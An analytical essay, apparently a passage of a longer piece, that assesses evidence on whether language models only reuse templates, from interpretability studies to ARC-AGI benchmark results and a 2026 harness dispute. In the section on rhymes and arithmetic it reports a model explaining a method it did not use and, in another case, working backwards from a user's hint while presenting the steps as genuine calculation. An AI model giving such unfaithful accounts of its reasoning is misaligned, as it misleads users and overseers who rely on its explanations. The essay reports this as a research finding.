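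A table entry contains the whole answer, but a template leaves part of it open, and something has to choose what goes there. A list of about 200 pairs is enough to complete "The capital of [country] is [city]", but no list will cover every case of "[number] times [number] is [number]", so filling the last slot requires a calculation or at least a good approximation. Saying that a model fills templates therefore leaves out how it chooses what goes in the slots, which is the part of the process that matters most for its abilities.

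### How few words can carry a proof

The share of templated words in a text is a poor measure of how much its author had to work out. Here is a common textbook version of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, with one choice in italics.

> Suppose, for the sake of contradiction, that there are only finitely many primes, and let p₁, p₂, …, pₙ be a complete list of them. Consider the number N = p₁p₂…pₙ + 1. Since N is greater than 1, it has a prime factor p. By assumption, p is on the list, so p divides the product p₁p₂…pₙ. But p also divides N, so it divides the difference between them, which is 1. This is a contradiction, since no prime divides 1. Hence there are infinitely many primes.

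Almost every phrase in Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, including "Consider the number", appears in many other proofs. The proof works because it then defines N as the product of all the primes on a supposedly complete list, plus 1. Without the 1, every prime on the list would divide N and there would be no contradiction. Adding 2 instead would also fail, because N would be even and 2 is already on the list. Subtracting 1 would work. Someone counting stock phrases could cover nearly the whole proof and still miss the choice of N, the one part somebody had to think of.

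In the standard measure of information, a token with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. Suppose that in a 200-token answer, 180 tokens are predictable, with a probability of about 0.93 and so about 0.1 bits each. The other 20 are decisive, with a probability of 1/64 and so 6 bits each. The predictable tokens carry about 18 bits in total and the decisive ones 120, so 10% of the text carries about 87% of the information.

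Bits don't measure thought either. A character's name in a story may be hard to predict but unimportant. The number of bits also depends on which model is predicting. A model that has memorised Euclid's proof gives "+ 1" a probability close to 1, so for that model the step carries almost no information. The same is true of the answer to a sum when a model has just worked it out and is about to write it down. To tell these two cases apart, researchers have to look at the training data or inside the model.

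### Matching a model with n-gram rules

Some of this research finds processes that resemble templates. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tested how often simple rules based on short phrases make the same prediction as a language model. Each rule uses up to seven preceding tokens, some of which it may ignore or replace with a wildcard that matches any token. It then predicts the token that most often followed matching passages in the training data. One children's story contained the words "Roxy loved to climb". After "Roxy loved to", a small model trained on such stories predicted "play", as did a rule that matched a full stop, any one token and then "loved to".

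For every token in a set of new texts, Nguyen searched 378 rules for the one whose probabilities came closest to the model's. That rule's top prediction matched the model's 79% of the time for children's stories and 68% for Wikipedia. The models were very small by current standards, with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights.

These percentages are inflated because Nguyen picked the best of 378 rules for each prediction after seeing what the model had predicted. One fixed procedure, which predicts from the longest run of up to seven preceding tokens that occurs in the training data, matched the models 57% and 44% of the time. Nguyen therefore calls the rules descriptions of the predictions, not explanations.

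Still, 57% agreement is high for such a crude procedure. Part of it comes from the predictability of children's stories, since any competent predictor will follow "once upon a" with "time". Nguyen also found that the model's predictions at first came closer to rules that used four tokens or fewer, then moved away from them later in training while continuing to approach rules that used six or seven. Nguyen doubts that rules about particular tokens could explain how a leading model writes a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics, but speculates that rules about broader categories of words might.

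### Copying and arithmetic inside a model

Nguyen treated the models as black boxes. Other researchers measure the activity of a model's parts and change it to see how the output changes. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, which copy earlier text. They are a type of attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. If a story has mentioned "Mrs. Okonkwo" and the text reaches "Mrs." again, an induction head finds the token that followed "Mrs." last time and makes it more likely to come next.

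We could write this pattern as a template, "A B … A B", in which the slots A and B take any token. Induction heads also continue repeated sequences of random tokens that can't have occurred in the training data. The stored pattern therefore works as a rule with variables, which Gary Marcus thinks these models lack, although copying is a very simple rule. The causal evidence is strongest for small models and less direct for large ones.

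Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four open models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find which parts of a model mattered, they replaced the activity of one part at a time with its activity on a different arithmetic problem and measured how much the answer changed. A small set of neurons (units whose activity is a single number), about 200 in each of the later layers, was enough to reproduce most of the performance.

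Many of these neurons follow a narrow rule, or heuristic. One neuron in Llama 3 8B becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of the numbers in that range. Others respond to features of the input, such as whether the first number is even. An invented example shows how rules like these can produce an exact answer:

| Rule | Numbers that fit all the rules so far |
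|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 31 numbers |
| The result ends in 8 | 158, 168, 178 |
| The result leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3 | 158 |

None of the rules contains the answer to 226 − 68, but if each rule adds a little to the score of every number that fits it, 158 gets three additions and no other number gets more than two.

When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell less. Sums usually depend on several heuristics, so the rest could partly make up for the missing one. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that applied to a particular sum reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of other neurons.

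The researchers conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. The number of possible sums supports the claim about memorisation. There are about 500,000 ways to add two whole numbers with a total of at most 1,000, and the researchers identified 3,200 important neurons for addition, which is too few for each sum to have its own. The mechanism is template-like in that it recognises stored patterns, but these are patterns in numbers, which we could not have guessed from the text "158".

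It also has the kind of weakness that premise 3 predicts. The combined heuristics sometimes push too weakly towards the right number, whereas a correct procedure for column subtraction works every time. It is unclear how far this extends. The models had to answer in a single token without writing out any steps, and they treated a number like 226 as one unit, which rules out working digit by digit. The researchers also defined the types of heuristic themselves, so these may not be the most natural categories for the model.

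Next-token training can also produce something closer to an algorithm. Gilestro cites a study by Neel Nanda and colleagues of small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The networks first memorised examples and later developed a general method based on trigonometric identities. Gilestro also cites Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and then recovered the state of the board from its internal activity. Nikankin and colleagues cite a later analysis in which an Othello model picks out legal moves using many heuristics. Both descriptions could be right, because a model can keep track of a board by applying many narrow rules.

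### Rhymes planned in advance

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". The researchers found that a representation of "rabbit" was already active before the model wrote the first word of that line. When they suppressed it, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted the idea of "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

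A process that chose each word only for its fit with the last few words would not represent the rhyme so early. But a template filler could, since the end of the line is a slot, and many human poets also settle the rhyme first. The rest of the line also changed to suit the new ending, which is more telling because it means the model can't simply have retrieved a finished line with a blank at the end.

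In another experiment, Claude added 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the total, while another computed its last digit, 5. Combining the two gave 95. This resembles the way Nikankin and colleagues' models combined ranges and remainders, although the two studies used different methods and models.

When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the usual school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That explanation follows a template found in many arithmetic books, but it does not describe what the researchers observed in the model. The post also reports a harder problem where a user had given a hint about the answer. Claude worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to the suggested answer, then presented them as an ordinary calculation. In both cases, a reader who inferred the process from the text would have been wrong. The sum is stronger evidence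 against premise 2, because the explanation looks exactly like stock material even though the model used a different method to get the number.

These findings have important limits. The method, set out in *Circuit Tracing*, traces steps through a "replacement model", in which more interpretable components imitate parts of the original. The replacement might reach the same output by a different route, so the researchers check their findings by intervening in the original model, as they did with the rabbit. Even on short prompts, though, the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and a person needs hours to make sense of the result. The couplet shows that a model can plan a few words ahead, but not how often it does so.

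### Training documents behind an answer

Another approach is to find which training documents made an answer more likely. Documents that contain the answer to a maths question should matter most if the model retrieves it, while documents that show the method should matter more if the model works it out. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested this on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

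The direct test would be to train a model again without a given document and see how its answers change. Nobody could afford to do this for millions of documents, so the researchers estimated the effect with an influence function:

influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The term ∇L(x, θ) describes how the loss on document x changes with the weights, ∇f(θ) does the same for the log probability of the model's answer, and H describes how the overall training loss curves around the current weights. A document gets a high score if learning more from it would make the answer more probable.

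Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million document extracts for their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. A typical factual question asked for the height of the tallest mountain. The mathematical questions involved short calculations such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, or a simple equation. The researchers then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential extracts for each question.

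| | 7-billion-weight model | 35-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps elsewhere in the sample, but the documents containing them had little influence. For slope questions, the influential documents included program code and worked explanations of the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Such documents were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one.

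A document that influenced a model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to the others, even though the numbers were different. To check whether this was only because the questions looked alike, the researchers tried similarly worded questions that required no calculation, and the pattern mostly disappeared. However, some of the pattern in the slope questions seemed to come from how the models laid out their steps.

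The sample covers only a small part of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for sums with such small numbers, and I see no reason to disagree about multiplication by 7. They also left out the fine-tuning data and deliberately chose kinds of problems that the models usually got right.

They describe the models' approach as unlike retrieval, but it is still a form of reuse, because the slope formula is a template for solving a problem, with slots for four coordinates. A defender of premise 2 could fairly cite this result as support. But the same description fits a pupil who learned the formula at school and applies it to a new pair of points. The pupil and the model both use a method they didn't invent to calculate an answer that isn't in the textbook.

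### Instructions for invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried to design tasks that models could not solve with stored patterns of wording. They described the rules of invented languages to GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3, which they tested with and without written reasoning. The prompts contained no example answers, and the correct answers looked very different from ordinary text. Each model answered each task 50 times.

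The first set of tasks used pairs of letters that are rare in English. In one condition, the researchers asked the models for an English story. In another, they included the rare pairs in the prompt but still asked for an ordinary story. In the last, they described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The table gives the median share of letter pairs in the output that were on the rare list, after the researchers removed surrounding commentary.

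| | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, rare pairs in the prompt | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

If the models had just echoed unusual material from the prompt, the last two columns would be similar. Llama 3, a base model, did much worse, and its output in the new language did not reliably differ from its output when it had seen only the pairs.

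In a second set of tasks, the models had to add an extra, irrelevant verb ending in "-qw" beside each main verb. When the instructions also required the extra verb to be unrelated to the main one, the pairs became less similar in meaning in every model. Verbs that appear close together usually belong to the same topic, so the models were moving away from a strong pattern in their training data.

The hardest tasks were translations between invented systems. In one, "-qw" marked the past tense in the first system and the future in the second, and two other endings also changed places, so copying the endings would give the wrong tenses. This task combined about 15 requirements. Every model came closer to the correct answer than random strings did, but that is a low bar because the prompt contained some of the right letters. A second translation task removed that help by requiring digits and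 punctuation absent from the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the median score was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama 3. Some of the translations by Qwen3 with reasoning matched the answer key exactly.

Zimmerman and colleagues checked whether the models could have been trained on the tasks. They searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from the prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. They also used n-gram statistics from these collections to continue 12 versions of the translation prompts. The top prediction appeared in the correct answer in only one case, and it was in the wrong place. The training data of GPT-4o and Qwen3 are private, so the search can't rule out earlier exposure, but chance exposure to these particular languages seems very unlikely.

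The study is strong evidence against the view that models only follow surface patterns of words, which is how the researchers define the strong form of the stochastic parrot claim. It is weaker evidence against templates in general, because puzzle books and language courses are full of instructions to replace one set of symbols with another, and a model could have learned a general method for following them. But to work here, that method would need slots that accept symbols and meanings the model has never seen together. The steep fall in scores on the last task suggests that for most of these models, all from 2025 or earlier, the slots accepted some new contents much more easily than others.

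### Several processes in one answer

Nobody has traced how a model writes a complete essay or a long proof, so any account of the whole process is partly guesswork. The best guess is that a model combines many processes, and that their shares change from one token to the next. In the answer "The slope is 3", short-phrase statistics might be enough to predict "The slope is". A method learned in pretraining could determine that the coordinates should be subtracted, and a combination of heuristics could produce the 3. If the same problem appears often enough in the training data, the model might instead have memorized the 3, and the answer would read the same.

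Premise 2 therefore does not follow from text. I think the evidence supports well the weaker claim that models depend heavily on patterns from their training data, including patterns for solving problems. But this claim gives no reason to expect the sharp limit in premise 3 unless the patterns work only with familiar contents. The arithmetic heuristics suggest that some patterns do become unreliable with unfamiliar contents, while induction heads can copy tokens in combinations that no training text contains. Researchers can test where a method stops working by altering problems that a model already solves.

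## Whether models fail when problems depart from familiar forms

Suppose a model can solve the problem about two pipes that fill a tank in 3 and 6 hours. We could rename the pipes "glorps" and the tank a "zint", explain both words in the prompt, and change nothing else. A model that has stored a method only for pipes, painters and other familiar workers should now fail, while one that has learned a rule with variables should do as well as before. If premise 3 is true, then, performance should collapse when a problem keeps its logic but loses its familiar form.

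A model's drop in performance on unfamiliar forms has to be large to count as evidence that it relies on templates, because people also do worse on them. In 1982 the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox showed students four cards and asked which ones they would have to turn over to check a rule. In one version the cards had letters and numbers, and a card with an A on one side had to have a 3 on the other. In another, each card stood for a person in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and beer drinkers had to be over 19. The correct choices follow the same pattern in both versions. They are the A and the number that isn't 3, or the beer and the age that is too low. About three quarters of the students solved the bar version, and none solved the version with letters. Griggs and Cox thought the students were drawing on memories of the drinking law. Psychologists have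 since disputed whether a rule about what people may do has the same logic as a rule about letters and numbers. A similar doubt can arise about whether an altered problem given to a model has the same logic as the original.

So a drop alone is weak evidence. It supports premise 3 if the model's score falls almost to the level of guessing even though it can explain the new terms and has room to work, while people under the same conditions keep most of their score. In long problems, a slight loss of reliability can look like a missing ability. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will solve about 82% of 20-step problems (0.99²⁰), but if an unfamiliar form lowers its accuracy per step to 95%, it will solve only about 36%. And if the limit is inherent to language models, later models should have it too.

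### A store of small programs

François Chollet has given the most precise version of premise 3. On his account, a language model learns a huge number of small programs from human writing. When given a prompt, it fetches the program that fits best and runs it on the new input. In December 2024 he summed this up as "memorize, fetch, apply". In his view, such a system can reach any level of skill at the tasks its training data cover, given enough data, but it cannot put together a new program when none of the stored ones fits.

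Chollet therefore separates skill from intelligence. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his comparison with roads: skill is like travelling on an existing network, and intelligence is like building new roads to places it doesn't reach. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* has a long formula for this. Much simplified, and for tasks on which a system reaches a given level of skill, it is

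intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are the knowledge the system starts with, experience is its practice on the task, and generalisation difficulty is how far the test differs from that practice. If one player masters a new board game after 10 games and another reaches the same level after 10 million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent. An exam score measures only skill, because developers can raise it by adding training data.

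Under this version of premise 3, models are limited by a problem's novelty rather than its difficulty. A model might solve a very hard problem of a familiar type but fail an easy puzzle of an unfamiliar type, which is why Chollet tests models with puzzles that ordinary people can do.

### Extrapolation directed by context

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) take a middle position in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*. They give a model the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", and it answers 12. To get this answer, the model has to work out that the plus sign here means a + b + 1. In ordinary text, "8 + 3 =" almost always continues with 11, so they regard the answer as evidence against the view that models are stochastic parrots.

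They propose that a model extrapolates from regularities in its training data, and that the prompt determines which regularities it uses. They call this context-directed extrapolation. A base model needs examples in the prompt, while a tuned model can often manage with an instruction. The result looks like parroting when the task closely resembles the training data, and like reasoning when the prompt steers the model towards useful data. If the data are missing, or the prompt doesn't lead the model to use them, the model makes something up.

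The arithmetic example is weaker evidence than intended. Puzzles that give the plus sign a new meaning are common on the web, so a model could have a stored template, a + b + c, and need only to find c from the examples. Solving the puzzle this way would refute the crude version of the parroting claim, but Chollet could accept it without changing his view.

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues describe the limit of models' abilities using a scale from educational research that runs from remembering to understanding to applying. A pupil who can explain what a verb is and pick one out in her own language understands the idea. A linguist applies it when she works out which words are verbs in a language new to her, without being told how verbs look there. The researchers think models reach understanding but not application. They also hold that more training won't extend models' reasoning indefinitely,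 and that models' abilities are predictable and controllable.

Some of their evidence is old. In one test they cite, models had to spot a faux pas in a short story, such as a guest telling his host that he dislikes apple pie when the host has just made one. The best models scored 0.4, while children aged 9 to 11 scored 0.82. Those models were versions of Flan-T5, which is very small by current standards.

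Their theory is also hard to refute, because they say that no test can establish application unless it rules out both memory and extrapolation from the context. Ruling out memory is reasonable, but every prompt supplies some context and a model always has some training data to extrapolate from, so any success could count as extrapolation. The linguist is more useful because she shows the kind of task on which models should fail, which is one where they have to discover the generalisation for themselves.

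### Old logic in new words

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues took 11 tasks that models could do and changed one assumption in each. For example, they changed addition from base 10 to base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89, because 7 + 2 gives 0 and carries 1, and so does 2 + 6 + 1. Other tasks swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops in chess, or used premises that contradict common sense. Separate questions checked whether a model understood the change, for instance by asking which number comes next when counting in base 9.

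GPT-4 and the other models did clearly worse on the changed versions, but still better than chance. A method that worked only in base 10 would get almost no sums right in base 9, and a fully general method would get as many right as in base 10, so neither would produce this result. People would also make more mistakes in base 9, but someone who understands carrying could get most sums right with a pencil and enough time.

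The sharpest failure is in planning. In Blocksworld, a standard test in AI research, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one at a time. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues report results from Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues, who found that people produced a working plan for 78% of the problems and GPT-4, at best, for 35.6%. In a "Mystery" version, the researchers renamed everything but kept the structure. Picking up a block became "attack", unstacking became "feast", and an empty hand became "harmony". GPT-4's score fell to 0% without an example and 2% with one.

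That comes close to the collapse that premise 3 predicts. The comparison lacks a human score on the renamed version, which is needed as a control because most people would find it confusing to reach a goal by attacking and feasting. A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions because it doesn't use the meanings of the names.

The gap narrowed in later models. When Valmeekam and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. Unlike GPT-4, o1-preview had been trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. In late 2025, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, a well-known planning program. Renaming still lowered GPT-5's score, though by less than it had lowered the scores of earlier models. GPT-4's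 score of zero on the renamed problems therefore did not reflect a limit on language models in general.

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made smaller changes in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 school maths problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, then filled the slots with new values 50 times. Most of the roughly two dozen models they tested did somewhat worse on the new versions, but GPT-4o still got about 95% right, so it could evidently solve these problems with any reasonable numbers in the slots.

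They also added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, whatever their size. Some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such clauses lowered scores by as much as 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 points for o1-preview.

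Models that subtracted the kiwis seem to have applied a solution template, since a number that follows "but" in a school problem usually has to be used in the calculation. A pupil who has learned that textbook problems contain only what the solver needs might make the same mistake for the same reason. Still, a loss of 65 points on problems this simple is good evidence that the weaker models relied on the usual form of a word problem. o1-preview lost much less, which is evidence that this reliance can decrease.

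Grammar can mislead a model too. *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, by Shaib and colleagues, reported that models associate sentence patterns with particular topics. "Where is Paris located?" has an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. A model may also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but makes no sense. This is a fairly clear case of template use, since the model has responded to the sentence's pattern rather than its meaning. But the familiar place name also makes "France" a reasonable guess at what the user wanted, and one nonsensical question cannot show how often such associations cause wrong answers to sensible ones.

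### Training a model from nothing

Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial model knows exactly which forms are familiar to it. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) by training very small models from scratch on strings of letters. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate step. One operation replaced each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so ABCD became NOPQ. Another shifted the letters' positions, so ABCD might become BCDA.

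The models were right every time on combinations of operations they had been trained on. They were almost always wrong on new combinations of the same operations, even when their written steps looked sensible. They also failed on strings of a new length. A small amount of further training on the new cases quickly restored their performance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chains of thought reflect patterns in the training data and break down outside them.

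The conclusion seems right for these models, and the drop is very large. But a model trained on only two operations, with strings of one length, did not need to learn that operations can be combined in any order. Large models are trained on text in which people combine millions of procedures. The FLAN models, trained on dozens of datasets, improved on types of task left out of their training. Zhao and colleagues' experiment therefore shows what narrow training produces, but not how much variety a model needs before it can combine operations freely.

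Zimmerman and colleagues later ran a similar test using invented languages, and the one model that wrote out its reasoning did far better than the rest on the hardest translations. But each of these experiments covers only a few models at one point in time. To see whether an apparent limit lasts, we need a test that researchers have repeated for years.

### The ARC puzzles

In 2019 Chollet designed a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. A rule might be, for example, that every area enclosed by a blue line turns yellow. The rules rely on ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry, but each puzzle has its own rule, so a store of ready-made solutions should be of little use.

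For years the results supported Chollet's view. Scores rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes. Models improved enormously at exams over the same period. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, which share the test puzzles' format but not their rules.

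Chollet said this adaptation to new tasks was "never seen before in the GPT-family models". In his explanation, o3 no longer just fetched a program but seemed to build one on the spot, by searching through many possible chains of thought for one that fitted the puzzle. He could therefore keep his claim that language models fetch and apply programs, while granting that a system built on such a model can do more.

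The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, require solvers to combine several ideas in new ways. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that the average person scored 60% and o3 at medium effort scored about 3%. The released o3 was not the version that did so well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, and it mostly timed out at high effort. The comparison between the two benchmarks is therefore rough, but the drop is large enough to count as a collapse.

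It lasted less than a year for the best commercial systems. Chollet thinks OpenAI spent tens of millions of dollars in 2025 on training for ARC-AGI-2, using the public puzzles to generate many more. He calls this "preemptive brute forcing" because the company tries to guess every possible task in advance (wjfox and funkervogt quote his remarks in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*). By December 2025 the top scores were between 40% and 50%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from the foundation that now runs the tests, reports that the best entry in that year's open competition scored 24% and cost only $0.20 per puzzle.

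It is reasonable to suspect that the models brute forced ARC-AGI-2 by training on generated examples. Puzzles of a different kind, for which those examples would be useless, can test this. If the models had learned only ARC-AGI-2, they should do badly on the new puzzles.

Competition entries have also improved. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results the foundation released on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%. ARC Prize's rules require entries to run without internet access, so they cannot use GPT or Claude. One model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, more than ten times o3's score in April 2025. A model that small cannot store a large library of human writing, although it can specialise in grid puzzles.

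### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the new kind of test, a model sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of actions it may take, but gets no rules, goal or description of the objects. It has to find out what the actions do, guess what counts as winning, and apply what it learns to harder levels. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the scoring compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with the number people needed on their first encounter, so blind trial and error earns little. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

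This test is close to the linguist's task, since nobody supplies the generalisation. It also comes close to measuring intelligence as Chollet defines it, because each action is a unit of experience. When the test opened on 25 March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for the leading models. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still below 1% a month or two later. Chollet's account predicts such low scores for models with a large store of puzzle solutions and no experience of the new format.

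Scores then rose within months. The table shows official results with the standard setup, and results with a second setup that lets a model keep its earlier reasoning. OpenAI itself tested GPT-5.6 Sol with the second setup.

| Model | Standard setup | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
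| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The December figures are from Faisal. The dates in the table are those of the results. The best entry in the open competition scored 72.56%. Commercial models are again excluded there because there is no internet access.

### The harness dispute

The two columns differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model sees at each step and what it can remember. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it has written, but its hidden reasoning is lost after each move. The other harness, the provider adapter, uses two features that OpenAI offers its customers. One keeps the hidden reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises a long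 conversation so that the model can continue it.

The dispute began when Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI says in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the low score puzzled it because Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. With the two settings enabled, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with the software around it. ARC Prize replied that using a single setup for everyone makes comparisons between companies fair.

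Some later comparisons were unfair. OpenAI compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores probably come from different sets of games. Zeng and colleagues report an ordinary score of 13.33% for Sol on the public games, and 38.3% is about three times that, which fits the title of OpenAI's post. The official 7.8% comes from games that ARC Prize does not publish. intenex, a commenter on Hacker News, quotes a scorecard note that puts Sol at roughly 30% with the better harness, about level with Opus 5. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that many news reports, including her own outlet's, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% although the harnesses were different. With the standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still an eightfold increase in about two months.

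The Decoder reports that Chollet, responding to OpenAI's results, ruled out any harness that was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of it. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report them and their cost. This rule is sensible, and the 99.9% score is legitimate under it.

Premise 3 turns on whether the harness supplied solutions. The provider adapter contains nothing about the games. It gives the model a better memory, and a person who forgot her reasoning after every move would play badly too. The scores at different reasoning settings also suggest that the adapter helps through memory. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, with the lowest score at "none". With the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the maximum setting and 17.5% at "low". If there was little hidden reasoning to retain at "none", much of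 the benefit probably came from how the adapter handled the record of the game.

Zeng and colleagues built a harness of the other kind, which has a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. With it, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 99% on the public games, and Sol reached 95.35%. They reran games with low scores using a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which raised the totals. They also gave the models a method, so the scores are little evidence of what the models would do unprompted. But the method (guess the rules, check them, plan) is about as general as a template can be, and the models had to work out the rules themselves.

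### How Astra played

ARC Prize also found that, in its notes, Astra invented a compact notation for each game. One entry, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is an ordered plan for changing the lengths of coloured mechanisms. Others recorded the coordinates of the controls, or the player's position and direction on a given turn. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely.

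These notes are better evidence about the process than Claude's explanation of 36 + 59, which described a method the model had not used. With the standard harness, Astra has to work from its notes on later moves, so a note that misdescribed the game would lead to bad play.

In a separate setup, Astra could write and run code. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding paths, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what it observed. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so comparing these runs with theirs would be unfair. But Astra did extend a solution as it discovered new rules, which Chollet said a system that only fetches programs could not do.

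The comparison with people used the provider adapter and no code. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. Astra used fewer actions than that on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, even once models could finish the games. Astra's result refuted that prediction, which ARC Prize was best placed to make, and so is stronger evidence than an explanation found afterwards. However, the number of actions doesn't measure effort, because Astra can work through many possible moves before it makes one, and only the move it makes is counted.

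Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet found progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and that he now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. He does not think Astra has reached it. In a post he reviewed, ARC Prize describes "meaningful progress towards generalization" and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

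Gary Marcus took the result as support for his view that reasoning needs explicit symbols. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the games, though he adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is. He may be right that reasoning needs such symbols, but if so, a language model can produce and use them, so his view no longer supports the fixed limit in premise 3.

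### The form of premise 3 that survives

The three-premise argument's conclusion doesn't follow, whether or not Astra plays by recombining stored patterns. If it does, then recombination is enough to learn an unfamiliar game, and premise 3 is false in its strict form. If it doesn't, then premise 2 is false of Astra.

Another reply is that OpenAI may have trained Astra on thousands of similar games, which would explain some of the speed of the improvement. But the rules of the unpublished games would still have been new to it, so what it learned from practice would have to be a general way of working out rules. A person who had that ability after playing many games would get credit for it. The limit that Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues propose between understanding and applying faces the same difficulty.

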